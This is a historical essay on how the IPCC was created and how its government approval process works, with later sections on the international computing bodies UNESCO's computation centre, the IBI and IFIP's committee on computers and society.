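Obasi's staff also influenced how much the panel would cover. An assessment limited to physical science would have been quicker and could have been more authoritative, because estimates of economic damage and policy costs are much less certain than estimates of warming. A broader one could show where gaps in one discipline affected the conclusions of another. N. Sundararaman, an American scientist on loan to WMO from the Federal Aviation Administration, preferred the broader approach. In the early 1970s he had worked on the Climatic Impact Assessment Program, a US study of similar scope, and he urged former colleagues in the American agencies to follow its example. He helped draft the Executive Council's 1987 request and became the IPCC's secretary in May 1988.

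The Executive Council met again from 7 to 16 June 1988 and agreed to establish the panel. WMO's *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (1988), the resolution it adopted, tasked the panel with assessing the scientific information and formulating "realistic response strategies". The panel would report to the governing bodies of both WMO and UNEP. Governments could choose their representatives, but the council recommended people of as high a rank as possible who knew about science, the environment and policy. If a government chose someone from its weather service, the council preferred the country's permanent representative at WMO, who was usually the head of the service.

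### Sponsorship without ICSU

WMO's narrow remit was the main argument for bringing in UNEP. The Americans had some reservations because Tolba had alienated several of their Latin American allies during the ozone negotiations. Joint sponsorship gave the panel UNEP's expertise without leaving Tolba in sole charge.

ICSU had co-sponsored the 1985 Villach conference, but it did not sponsor the IPCC. Agrawala gives two reasons. ICSU was more interested in research than in policy, and in 1986 it had set up a large new programme on global change, the International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme. It was also a non-governmental body, which made it an awkward sponsor for an intergovernmental one.

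ICSU's scientists still took part in the work. An ICSU observer attended the first meeting of the IPCC's Bureau, its small coordinating committee, in February 1989. According to the IPCC (1989), representatives of two research programmes that ICSU ran or shared with WMO were to write the scientific report's section on future observations. But ICSU had lost its say over who wrote the assessment and how, a considerable change from 1985.

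### Whether the summer of 1988 produced the IPCC

In 1989 Michael Oppenheimer wrote that the workshop at Bellagio had provided a basis for the Toronto conference, which had then given impetus to the formation of the IPCC. The dates do not support this account, though it is easy to believe because the Toronto conference took place in June 1988, during an American heat wave, and the panel first met that November.

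| Date | Steps towards the IPCC | Events often credited with causing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | US agencies discuss Tolba's letter | |
| May–June 1987 | WMO and UNEP call for an intergovernmental mechanism | |
| September–November 1987 | Drafting continues in Washington | Workshops at Villach and Bellagio |
| 25 March 1988 | WMO writes to governments | |
| 7–16 June 1988 | WMO's Executive Council agrees to establish the panel | |
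| 23 June 1988 | | James Hansen testifies to the US Senate |
| 27–30 June 1988 | | Toronto conference |
| 9–11 November 1988 | First session of the IPCC | |

Agrawala uses the 1987 decisions to reject the claim that Hansen's testimony and the Toronto conference led to the panel's creation. The record of the June 1988 WMO council meeting strengthens the argument, because members discussed the Toronto conference as a future event. WMO had agreed to the panel's name, its two tasks and its reporting line before Hansen spoke and the delegates met in Toronto.

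The workshops may still have affected what the panel was asked to do. In 1987 WMO asked for assessments of the size, timing and impact of climate change, and a year later it added response strategies. The 1988 resolution mentions recent international meetings that had suggested actions "towards developing policies for responding to climatic change". *Developing Policies for Responding to Climatic Change* was the title of the report on the Villach and Bellagio workshops, so whoever drafted the resolution had very likely read it. UNEP had also requested a report on possible responses, before the workshops took place. The workshops and UNEP's request could both have contributed to the wider remit, but this evidence doesn't prove why it grew.

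The heat and the publicity probably also made governments more willing to send people in November, and to send more senior ones. Franz counts the weather among the developments that pushed climate change up the international agenda, but it could have done so without affecting the decision to create the panel.

### The first session

James Bruce, who had chaired the 1985 Villach conference and was now WMO's acting deputy secretary-general, opened the IPCC's first session in Geneva on 9 November, according to UNEP and WMO's *WMO/UNEP Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (1988). Representatives of 35 governments attended and elected Bert Bolin as chairman.

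Sundararaman's background papers had left open whether the panel should have three working groups or five. Tolba settled the matter in his opening address by suggesting three, on science, impacts and policy responses, and most delegations agreed. Governments had already negotiated which countries would provide the chairs.

| Working group | Subject | Chair | Plans by February 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
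| I | Climate science | John Houghton, United Kingdom | A review of about 200 pages, without new model runs |
| II | Environmental and social impacts | Yuri Izrael, Soviet Union | Studies of farming and forests, natural ecosystems, water, energy and health, and oceans and coasts |
| III | Response strategies | Frederick Bernthal, United States | Studies of how to limit climate change and how to adapt to it |

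Houghton and Izrael ran their countries' weather services and had long experience of WMO, while Bernthal was a State Department official. Governments also directly led the policy group's work on each subject. For example, Japan and China led on energy and industry, and West Germany and Zimbabwe led on farming and forestry. The groups worked in parallel and had about eighteen months to finish, so those studying impacts and policies could not wait for the scientists' conclusions.

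### Malta's resolution and its date

A few weeks before the first session, Malta submitted a draft resolution to the UN General Assembly. Malta wanted the IPCC to also review existing treaties and suggest elements for a climate convention. This was the reason for considering five working groups. Once the panel had decided on three, the legal questions went to the group on responses, under its American chairman.

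The Assembly adopted the text as Resolution 43/53 on 6 December 1988, almost a month after the panel's first session, so it endorsed an existing panel rather than creating one. Agrawala dates the adoption to January 1989, probably because the UN's printed copy carries the date 27 January. The Assembly also dropped Malta's main phrase, which treated the climate as part of the "common heritage of mankind", an expression from the law of the deep seabed that suggests shared ownership. It called climate change a "common concern" instead.

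Agrawala thinks Malta's draft gave added impetus to including response options, but WMO had already included them in June, so any impetus came after that decision. Malta's real contribution was to link the panel to a treaty. The Assembly asked the heads of WMO and UNEP to begin work immediately, through the IPCC, on recommendations that would cover a possible convention. When the Bureau met in February, the Maltese delegation pointed out that the group on responses did not seem to have dealt with this part of the request. After considerable discussion, according to the IPCC's record, the Bureau gave the job to the group's steering committee.

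### What the United States wanted

Much of the drafting in Washington is still obscure, and published accounts depend heavily on people who took part. Hecht, who worked on one of the proposals that led to the IPCC while at the National Climate Program Office, credits that office with a critical role in them. The history he wrote with Tirpak when both were EPA officials is also the main source for the dispute over Tolba's letter. They were well placed to know about the dispute, but their account probably presents the EPA fairly favorably.

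All Our Yesterdays gives the simplest explanation, which is that the State Department wanted to delay. It says the department feared being rushed into binding limits on carbon dioxide, as it felt had happened with ozone, and decided to slow everything down and let governments vet the science. It offers no evidence for this. Agrawala agrees that the administration wanted to delay, but he places the State Department among the supporters of a convention. A declassified State Department memorandum by Nitze, who later sat in the US delegation to the IPCC's Bureau, lists existing agreements that might be relevant to climate change, including WMO's convention and a 1975 treaty on energy. Officials would need such a list whether they were preparing for negotiations or hoping to show that a new treaty was unnecessary, and the memorandum doesn't make clear which purpose it served.

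Others think the main motive was control. Keele University's *IPCC* argues that the White House had seen how quickly governments agreed to ban CFCs and wanted partial control of the scientific advice before the same happened to carbon dioxide. But governments didn't sign the Montreal Protocol, the first agreement to limit CFCs, until September 1987, three months after WMO's decision. The earlier negotiations could have worried the White House, but Reagan also supported the protocol.

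Skodvin's evidence for control comes from the political scientists Peter Haas and David McCabe. Governments did not yet have a political body in which to negotiate climate policy, so they discussed it in the IPCC's group on responses. The United States chaired that group and reportedly used the position to argue that its domestic efforts were working and that further action was not urgent. This is good evidence of how American officials behaved once the IPCC existed, but weaker evidence of why they proposed an intergovernmental body, because the mechanism WMO requested in 1987 had no mandate to discuss responses. Skodvin also sees an advantage in the arrangement, since having the political arguments in Bernthal's group may have protected the scientific work in Houghton's.

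Another possibility is that the target was Tolba. Agrawala reports, without naming a source, that both WMO and the United States tried to stop Tolba from "capturing" climate change as he had captured ozone. Joint sponsorship is consistent with this. If the aim was to limit his control, it only partly succeeded, since he chose the number of working groups in his opening speech and also had the Bureau set up.

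The fourth reading, that officials wanted to draw other governments in, is true of at least the State Department and the EPA. The American draft supports this reading, since it asked for members from every region. A government that only wanted to control the science would have had little reason to invite so many others to help write it.

The evidence fits a compromise better than any single motive. A unified American strategy would not easily explain why the US representative at WMO resisted the plan, or why WMO had to send it out under its own name. Pearce and Mahony (2023) describe competing US departments that shared only a wish for government oversight. Within a month of the panel's first session, the General Assembly had asked it to help prepare for a treaty, which the White House had hoped to put off.

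Agrawala thinks these divisions also helped the science. None of the agencies, UN bodies or governments involved could run the panel alone, so they accepted Bolin, a respected and independent scientist, as chairman, and he attracted other scientists. The best researchers might have stayed away if a bureaucrat had held the post. The historian Hirst (2014) studied the panel's first eighteen months in *Balancing Scientific Credibility and Political Legitimacy* and found that by 1990 the IPCC could present itself as both scientifically credible and politically legitimate.

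### Agrawala's alternatives

One alternative Agrawala considers is that governments and the UN bodies could have negotiated a convention immediately after Villach, as Tolba wished. He thinks the science would have supported it, because knowledge of climate change in 1985 was about as good as knowledge of ozone when governments signed the Vienna Convention, and probably much better than knowledge of acid rain when they signed a treaty on that in 1979. The obstacle was political. In both earlier cases a group of influential governments already wanted a treaty, but no such group existed for climate. The Villach experts came mostly from rich countries and could not commit any government, and a serious response might eventually mean rebuilding the energy supply of most economies.

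This is convincing for a treaty that limited emissions, but less so for a bare framework like the Vienna Convention. If climate negotiators had started after Villach and moved as fast as the ozone negotiators, they could have had a framework ready around 1989, three years before the real one. The United States refused binding targets, so the 1992 treaty contained none, and the wait did not obviously produce stronger commitments.

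A second possibility was to strengthen the AGGG. Money and a duty to report would have corrected its most obvious faults. But the Department of Energy had rejected the Villach conclusions because officials had not written them, and it could have rejected anything written by the AGGG's six independent experts for the same reason, however well funded they were. Bolin later recalled that UNEP, WMO and the United States all thought the group lacked the necessary status and composition.

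The last alternative is an earlier intergovernmental panel. Agrawala rules out the 1970s because the science was still too thin, and puts the earliest opportunity just after the Villach conference. WMO's request came about twenty months later, which he considers unusually fast for international organisations. Even the earlier start assumes that the United States would have backed a panel in 1985, before its agencies began the argument that led them to propose one.

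## What government membership gives the IPCC and what it costs

The IPCC's 195 member governments agree on a report's outline before scientists start writing it. When the scientists have finished, the governments go through the report's summary sentence by sentence.

### How a report passes through the panel

Each assessment has three main reports, which now cover climate science, the effects of climate change, and ways to limit emissions. All three go through the same stages.

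1. Scoping: experts draft an outline, and governments agree on it in a plenary, a meeting of all members. For the seventh assessment, the experts met in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024 and governments agreed on the outlines the following February, according to the American Geophysical Union's *AGU and IPCC partner to expand access to publications*.
2. Nomination: governments and observer organisations, such as universities, propose authors. The IPCC's Bureau chooses among them, as the American Geophysical Union's *New US Academic Alliance for the IPCC opens critical nomination access* (2025) explains.
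3. Review: experts comment on a first draft, experts and governments on a second, and governments alone on a third. The authors, who are volunteers, revise the text after each round.
4. Approval: delegates meet the authors and agree on every line of the summary for policymakers. They decide by consensus, so one delegation can hold up a sentence. The authors can refuse wording that their chapters do not support.
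5. Acceptance: governments accept the chapters as a whole, without negotiating the wording.

Line-by-line approval therefore applies to about 30 pages of a report that may run to 3,000.

The first assessment had much looser rules. Agrawala found that the science group ran its review like a scientific journal's, while the impacts group at first planned to use only its own contributors as reviewers. The responses group consisted largely of lawyers and negotiators, and the Bureau did not require it to use expert review. The panel adopted common rules in June 1993, after the treaty negotiations brought much closer scrutiny from governments and the American fossil-fuel lobby.

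About 700 experts from 58 countries reviewed the second assessment's 1995 report on impacts, and 20 to 60 of them read each chapter. By the IPCC's count, the 2022 report on impacts had 270 authors from 67 countries, who cited more than 34,000 papers and received 62,418 comments, or about 230 per author.

Agrawala also found weaknesses in the review. American industry groups sent in identical comments as individual experts, as organisations and through the official US government review, which made a minority view look more common than it was. Reviewers who agreed with a draft rarely wrote to say so. IPCC authors had wide discretion over which comments to act on.

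### From the 1990 report to the climate convention

Governments approved the first assessment at Sundsvall, Sweden, in August 1990. The meeting ended at four in the morning, a day late. A British diplomat recalled that by then most of the delegates had gathered on the podium to shout at each other.

WMO and UNEP had already set up an eight-person task force in 1989 to prepare for a treaty, and three of its members came from the IPCC's group on legal measures. Tolba hoped to keep the talks small and technical, as he had with ozone. But Brazil and Mexico distrusted the IPCC, in which developing countries had played little part, and they considered climate change a question of economic development. They pressed the UN General Assembly to take over, and the United States eventually supported them. The Assembly created the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, which first met in February 1991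 under the French diplomat Jean Ripert. Bolin briefed every session on the IPCC's work, and the IPCC published an update shortly before the convention opened for signature in June 1992.

Ripert told Agrawala in 1997 that the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the IPCC. He thought membership had taught many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. Agrawala considers him a good witness because he was a diplomat from a country with little at stake, but Ripert had also worked within the IPCC, as chair of its committee on the participation of developing countries.

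Attendance figures partly support his explanation. The number of countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, rose from 14 at the panel's first session to 48 at Sundsvall. Still, "definitely not" seems too strong. Governments signed the ozone convention in 1985 and a biodiversity convention in 1992 without an intergovernmental science panel on either subject. More plausibly, a climate treaty would have come later without the IPCC, or fewer governments would have joined. The panel may have made more difference after 1992. Agrawala notes that interest in biodiversity soon faded while governments kept negotiating about climate, which he credits partly to the IPCC's second assessment.

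Of the three summaries in the first assessment, the one on climate science seems to have had the most influence. It predicted warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions kept growing, three times the limit the Bellagio workshop had proposed. According to Agrawala, most accounts say that negotiators were particularly struck by its statement that this would be faster than any warming in the past 10,000 years. Delegates agreed on less in the summaries on impacts and responses, which were more uncertain and depended more on value judgements. The science group was influential again in 1995, when it wrote that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence" on climate. The chief American negotiator, Timothy Wirth, cited this in arguing for binding commitments.

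This evidence comes from people's recollections, and Ripert himself also credited the group on responses, whose draft elements for a convention saved his committee from starting from scratch. The science summary probably did more than that group's work to persuade governments that they needed a treaty.

### Time and participation

Nine years passed between the completion of the fifth assessment in 2014 and the sixth in 2023. Negotiators were already complaining about the pace in 1994. That year Ripert's successor, Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, said that the IPCC had helped create the convention but was now telling it that the panel could not produce work at a client's request. He had hoped to use the results of an IPCC workshop at a meeting that August, but the workshop had slipped from April to October. The IPCC responded with technical papers, which authors could prepare in about six months. Governments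 did not have to approve these line by line because they drew on an assessment that had already been approved. For the same reason, the papers could not include newer research.

Developing countries found it easier to send delegates than to supply authors. The IPCC spent almost half of its trust fund on travel for experts from these countries, including about $254,000 for 85 trips in 1989. For the second assessment, each chapter had to have at least one lead author from a developing country. Roberto Acosta-Moreno of Cuba, one of the few people from a developing country to lead a chapter, said the work had helped train more than 50 Cuban scientists, but he thought Cuba had benefited because it already had trained people. A more balanced team of authors also could not make up for missing research. Authors often had to generalise from studies of a few rich countries.

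Government scrutiny gave poorer countries some protection. In 1995, a draft chapter on the economic costs of climate change valued a human life at $1.5 million in OECD countries and $150,000 in developing ones. Governments refused to approve the working group's report that July, the first such refusal in the IPCC's history. The plenary was the only place where many of these countries could publicly ask whether authors had considered their experts' comments.

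### Whether approval softens the findings

Line-by-line approval does not always weaken the IPCC's conclusions, although critics say it does because an oil exporter can hold out for vaguer wording. Delegates want different changes. Small island states push for stronger language about risk, while oil producers want more about uncertainty and about gases other than carbon dioxide. Developing countries want a summary to stress past emissions, most of which came from rich countries, which would rather stress future emissions elsewhere. All of these points can be scientifically accurate, so delegates can change a summary's emphasis without softening its findings.

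*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Katharine Mach and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts with approved texts. Summaries usually grew by 17 to 53 per cent during government review and approval, but they shrank when the subject was politically sensitive and delegates could not reach consensus. In the one summary whose revisions the study classified at every stage, authors made most of the changes before the approval session, mainly to improve clarity and rigour. Changes made in the session tended to add examples, policy relevance and nuances of expert judgement.

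These results count against the idea that governments routinely cut summaries down. They are weaker evidence on whether governments soften them, since delegates can also lengthen a text by adding caveats. Mach and two of her co-authors had helped run the impacts group during the fifth assessment, so they were partly studying their own work.

Cuts to the summaries are more worrying. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation in the fifth assessment, wrote in 2014 that delegates had removed almost three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject. The material remained in the chapter, but negotiators were unlikely to read that far, even though they were among the people most likely to need it.

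Scientists can also be cautious without government pressure. *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez et al., 2019) counted the standard terms for confidence and likelihood in the fifth assessment's report on climate science. The average confidence was "medium", which the paper called remarkably conservative and attributed to the IPCC's guidance to authors, the complexity of the research and the authors' exposure to political debate. But "medium" might be accurate, because the count does not measure how much confidence the evidence deserved. Government delegates do not edit most of the report, so line-by-line approval can't be the main source of its caution. Approval seems to do more damage to conclusions about which countries should act than to conclusions about the climate.

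Defenders of approval reply that it commits governments to the text, as the panel's designers intended. This is an advantage over the Villach and Bellagio statements, but the commitment is limited. In October 2018 governments approved an IPCC report on warming of 1.5°C. Two months later, at UN climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" it. American officials said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings.

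### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. He told federal agencies to stop participating in these bodies and funding them, according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026). The United States, whose officials had drafted the plan for the panel, thus gave up its part in approving the summaries.

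The United States had already reduced its participation a year earlier. Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* (2025) reported that the State Department had sent nobody to a plenary in China, and that NASA had stopped funding a unit that supported IPCC authors. American universities formed an alliance to nominate scientists in the government's place, and the IPCC chose its authors in August 2025, before the formal withdrawal.

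The alliance seems to have prevented a large loss of American authors. The current cycle has 46, more than from any other country, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Despite Trump, US Scientists Continue Work on Key Global Climate Reports*. That is down from 210 in the fifth assessment, but Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* puts the current number as high as in the sixth. If both are right, the drop came before Trump's second term.

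The withdrawal's effect on the IPCC's finances is harder to isolate. In March 2026 UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, said that the IPCC had been spending more than it received for several years, so its deficit predated the withdrawal. She warned that the trust fund could run out before the seventh assessment was finished. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) points out that the busiest part of the cycle was about to begin. The IPCC's chairman, Jim Skea, was less worried. He told Carbon Brief, a climate news site, that other countries had stepped in during Trump's first term and showed signs of doing so again. Sweden promised to raise its contribution by 150 per cent.

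### The timetable dispute

Governments have not agreed since 2024 on when to publish the seventh assessment's three main reports. The dispute is about the global stocktake, a review of progress that the 2015 Paris Agreement requires every five years. The next one ends at a UN climate conference in late 2028. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables still under discussion after an October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa.

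| Climate science | Impacts | Limiting emissions | Reports ready before the stocktake ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 |
| May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 |
| May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 |
| May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 |

The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, and under all of these timetables only the science report would be ready by then. The other two reports could at best inform the political decisions at the end of the stocktake.

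Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and Kenya want a later date. India argues that scientists from developing countries need time to participate properly, and Saudi Arabia argues that small government teams cannot cope with overlapping reviews. The IPCC's record gives these arguments some weight. But the least developed countries and small island states, which have some of the smallest teams, want all three reports in 2028, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026).

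Bill Hare of the research group Climate Analytics says most governments agree with them, but under the consensus rule a majority is not enough. In 1997 Agrawala suggested letting a large majority approve summaries, so that one or two governments could not block them. A similar rule would probably have ended the timetable dispute, although outvoted governments would have had less reason to stand by the result.

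The Addis Ababa meeting also failed to agree on a budget, and in November authors warned about money and the timetable in an open letter (Berwyn 2026, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*). Governments met again online and on 4 December agreed on a 2027 budget of about 10 million Swiss francs ($11.7 million). A French diplomatic source quoted in La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos* said opponents of the 2028 date had first proposed a partial budget that would have restricted the IPCC's work. They gave up after China changed its position.

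The IPCC announced that work on all its planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the science group, called this "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would go on under very difficult conditions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Governments put off talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, although report authors have been drafting since 2025.

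## What the international computing bodies worked on

The Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics (IBI), the only intergovernmental organisation devoted to computing, closed in April 1988, about two months before WMO's Executive Council agreed to establish the IPCC. The IBI had an assembly of member states and a permanent staff, and it had held world conferences. Computer scientists had their own federation, IFIP, with committees on subjects from software to the social effects of computers. The two organisations worked mainly on the shortage of computers in poor countries, the movement of data across borders, technical research, and the effects of computers on jobs and privacy.

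### A centre for a world with few computers

In 1946, while governments were still setting up UNESCO, the French delegation proposed an international computing laboratory. Computers were so rare and expensive that most countries could expect to use one only by sharing it. In 1949 a UN committee under the Harvard astronomer Harlow Shapley favoured Amsterdam, according to Bruderer's *In Pursuit of an International Computation Center in Europe*. UNESCO then invited bids, and Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland applied. Herman Goldstine, a colleague of the mathematician John von Neumann at Princeton, recommended Italy and proposed a computing service instead of a research laboratory. A conference in Paris chose Rome, and on 6 December 1951 its participants signed a convention for the International Computation Centre.

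UNESCO needed another ten years to find enough members. Pohle (2016) explains in *Information for All* that the United States and Britain were developing national centres and saw no advantage in paying for an international one. Developing countries either did not yet know what computers could do for them or could not afford the separate contribution. The centre was established in 1961. Bruderer says it opened in January 1962 and Pohle says it became operational in 1964, perhaps because it had too little money to do much at first.

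By then the plan had lost much of its purpose, because a country with its own computer had little need of a shared one. Italy's research council, for example, had bought a British Ferranti computer in 1955 for the Rome institute that had hoped for UNESCO's money. Weather services, by contrast, needed one another's observations. Bruderer calls the project largely a failure. The historian David Nofre argues that it at least helped spread computer technology to the four bidding countries. Bruderer disagrees in the case of Switzerland, where he thinks the bid delayed the building of a national machine.

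### The Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics

The centre was close to collapse by 1969, when its Argentine director, Fermín Bernasconi, began to reorganise it. In December 1974 its assembly confirmed a new name, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics (IBI), and a new purpose of helping governments use computers. The French scientist Philippe Dreyfus had coined the word "informatics" in 1962 from "information" and "automatic". Pohle notes that the word covers computer science as well as how people use computers and how computers affect society. She counts the IBI among the first international institutions to encourage thinking about these effects.

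*The Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics (IBI)* (1985), the bureau's description of itself, sets out a doctrine developed with its members. Under this doctrine, computing was essential to economic and social development, so governments had to control how it spread, and developing countries in particular needed an international body in which to prepare their policies. The bureau trained officials, sent technical missions, helped governments computerise their administrations, and paid for pilot projects that neighbouring countries could copy.

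Pohle finds strong technological determinism in this work. The bureau expected computers to carry poor countries past the industrial stage into a more rational and productive society. It did warn countries that they might one day lose their power to make decisions by depending on foreign technology, but its remedy was for each country to have more computers of its own.

### The 1978 conference and the "informatics order"

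The IBI and UNESCO held the first intergovernmental conference on computing policy at Torremolinos, Spain, in August and September 1978. About 300 representatives came from 78 countries. The two organisers had quarrelled throughout the preparations because the IBI considered itself the only competent institution in the field and UNESCO thought itself better able to cover the whole subject. Delegates discussed computers in industry, public administration and education, and adopted 44 recommendations. Pohle considers the recommendations superficial compared with the preparatory working groups' research.

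UNESCO's director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, told the conference that access to computing was synonymous with freedom. He warned that if computing stayed in the hands of a few, it could become "a redoubtable instrument of power" and leave other states independent only in name.

The bureau's membership grew to more than 40 states after the conference. Of these, only France, Italy and Spain were industrialised, and they paid nearly 90 per cent of the budget. No other rich country showed interest in joining. The United States, whose companies dominated the computer industry, would work with the bureau only through UNESCO.

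Bernasconi then began to campaign for a "New International Informatics Order". He borrowed from a movement of developing countries for a New World Information and Communication Order. *Contesting Freedom of Information* (Cong, 2022) describes that movement as a challenge to the power of a few mostly Western news agencies and to the technological dependence behind it. Bernasconi wanted similar principles for making and using computers. In 1981 a meeting in Mexico under President José López Portillo issued a declaration that unbalanced development of computing could worsen international tensions, but only twelve countries signed it.

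In its 1982 comments on the Mexico declaration, the bureau wrote that if the world failed to solve the problem of the unequal distribution of computers, there would be no informatics and no humanity either, because the two were already "two sides of the same coin". Later warnings about AI used surprisingly similar language about a different problem.

### Data flows and privacy

The bureau's other large subject was transborder data flow, the movement of machine-readable data between countries for processing, storage or use. It held world conferences on this in Rome in June 1980 and June 1984. Between the two, it organised expert working groups and surveyed how governments, telecommunications administrations and multinational companies handled such data. This work was fairly close to an assessment of the kind SCOPE produced. It showed that the bureau could convene experts, pay for a review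 and present the results at a world conference without the help of the major computer-producing country.

Governments worried that foreigners might come to know more about a country's economy than its own officials did. *Electronic Publishing and Information Flows* cites French concern about American economic models that forecast trends in France, and adds that how governments responded to the threat mattered more than whether it was real. Sauvant (1984) addressed the commercial side of data flows in *The Impact of Transborder Data Flows on International Trade and Investment* at the second Rome conference. Participants there suggested a committee to study policy, a programme to make officials in developing countries aware of the issues, and a third conference.

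Privacy was part of the same problem. A company could evade a strict national law by sending its records abroad for processing, and a government could respond by forbidding the export. Similar laws everywhere would remove the reason for both. The OECD adopted privacy guidelines in September 1980, and the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, opened a binding convention on personal data for signature in January 1981. Both texts limit what organisations may do with records about people and give people a right to see and correct their own records. Both treat the computer as a tool of whoever holds the records, and neither covers machines that might act against their owners' wishes.

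These agreements did not settle the wider argument about data flows. *Freedom of Information Versus National Sovereignty*, a law journal note, still called for a new global forum to deal with it, arguing that UNESCO had effectively ceased to be one.

### The bureau's closure and UNESCO's programme

UNESCO had good reason to keep its distance from Bernasconi's campaign. The United States was already criticising UNESCO over the communication order, and the bureau's plan to build up computer industries in developing countries threatened American sales. In 1983 UNESCO's member states dropped the idea of a second joint conference and decided to strengthen UNESCO's own computing work. The bureau changed course that year with a programme to transfer technology from rich countries to poor ones, but this did not win over its critics.

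A committee began preparing UNESCO's Intergovernmental Informatics Programme in 1984. *Intergovernmental Informatics Programme (IIP)*, the Union of International Associations' register entry, gives the programme's founding date as 8 November 1985, while Pohle dates its launch to 1986. The programme drew on UNESCO's regular budget, so governments did not have to pay a separate contribution as they did to the IBI. UNESCO knew that this might draw governments away from the IBI.

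France gave notice that it would leave the bureau in 1984, the year a French scientist, André Danzin, became president of the committee for UNESCO's new programme. Spain and Italy followed, and some developing countries could not pay their dues. The bureau's members voted to dissolve it in 1987. It closed the following April with 108 employees and debts of $20 million, and UNESCO declined to take on either.

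The UNESCO programme concentrated on teaching, on software suited to local languages and cultures, and on helping governments write computing policies. According to UIA, it helped set up regional computer networks in Africa, the Arab countries and Southeast Asia, and helped found a Latin American laboratory for protection against computer viruses. The laboratory seems to be the only item in UIA's list that concerns a danger from software itself. UNESCO had a separate General Information Programme from 1977. *International information policy* (Pohle, 2021) describes the disputes around that programme as being about whether information was a public resource or a commodity.

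### A federation of computing societies

IFIP was more stable, partly because its founders had decided to keep governments out. The American engineer Isaac Auerbach suggested an international computing conference to UNESCO in 1955. UNESCO agreed to sponsor one, but its policy was to start such activities and leave others to continue them. The conference drew about 1,800 people to Paris in June 1959. While preparing for it, Auerbach and his colleagues also planned an organisation to hold later ones.

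Auerbach (1985) recalls in *Recollections of the Founding President* that the founders chose a non-governmental federation without much debate. He had seen how slowly government bureaucracies moved, and he knew that many Americans did not want another organisation on the UN model. Each country would have one member, either its national computing society or, in some cases, its academy of sciences. At the Paris conference, an observer from the Polish Academy of Sciences asked that countries with a veto in the UN Security Council also have one in the federation. Auerbach settled the matter over coffee with a Soviet academician, A. A. Dorodnicyn, by explaining that the federation would not be a body of governments.

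Some academics on the organising committee doubted that computing needed a permanent body and wanted to limit the federation to ten years. They thought international cooperation was essential in astronomy or geology, but saw the computer only as a means of solving problems in their own fields. Auerbach believed that computers would extend the human brain as the Industrial Revolution had extended human muscle. After about a year of discussion, most of the committee sided with him.

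Thirteen societies had joined by 1 January 1960, when IFIP legally came into existence. Its first annual budget was $2,200. The American and Soviet members each gave $1,000 a year, most of the others gave $250, and UNESCO contributed $5,000 towards the first congress. After that, IFIP's income came from dues, conference surpluses and book royalties. This was enough for volunteers to hold meetings and publish proceedings, but not to commission a large study.

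IFIP joined ICSU in 1970, according to the International Science Council, so computer scientists had a place in the body that later co-sponsored the Villach conference. The International Science Council lists five aims for IFIP, which all concern promoting research, education, cooperation and the exchange of information, and none mentions risk. IFIP also has consultative status with the UN Economic and Social Council, but only on the roster, the lowest grade.

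### The Vienna conference and the committee on computers and society

About 5,000 people attended IFIP's 1965 congress in New York, but its programme did not cover the social effects of computing. Heinz Zemanek, an Austrian computer pioneer who worked for IBM, wanted to change this when he became IFIP's president in 1971. He failed to organise a conference on people and computers in 1972, but succeeded in Vienna in April 1974.

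The Human Choice and Computers conference brought together trade unionists, social scientists and computer specialists. After four plenary papers, they divided into eight mixed groups of about 16 people, which met for six two-hour sessions and drafted reports. The participants had some difficulty talking to each other. Computer specialists were surprised that others did not regard their inventions as neutral, and some participants took the sociologists' theories for a covert attack by management. According to Kreps and Fletcher, in *The impact of Human Choice and Computers and Technical Committee 9*, the participants shared a concern that employers were making people use computers in dehumanising ways. The participants concluded that human needs should come before technical and economic ones.

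They also wanted IFIP to review innovations for possible problems and to harmonise professional codes of practice. IFIP adopted its own code of ethics in 2020, 32 years after one of its committee chairmen started work on it.

The Vienna meeting led IFIP to create Technical Committee 9, on computers and society, in 1976. Its first chairman was Calvin Gotlieb of the University of Toronto, and its first two working groups, on computers and work and on social accountability, date from 1977. The committee continued the Vienna series with conferences in Baden, Austria, in 1979 and Stockholm in 1985. In the Stockholm proceedings Harold Sackman, then its chairman, set out its objectives in order of importance:

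1. protecting the rights of individuals
2. employment and the quality of life
3. solving problems that cross borders
4. international research on social effects
5. making computer professionals accountable to society
6. bringing the benefits of computing to everyone
7. protecting the rights of groups
8. planning and cooperation between countries
9. education across countries

The ranking puts privacy and jobs at the top, which reflects the committee's origins. The third and fourth objectives are broad enough to cover almost any effect of computers, so the ranking would not have excluded the concern that people might lose control of intelligent machines.

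### The two groups on artificial intelligence

In the same proceedings, published in 1986, Sackman named "robotics and artificial intelligence" among the new areas that would need research, along with home information systems and social networking. Kreps and Fletcher call the mention of social networking somewhat prophetic. They do not report him saying anything about what danger AI might pose.

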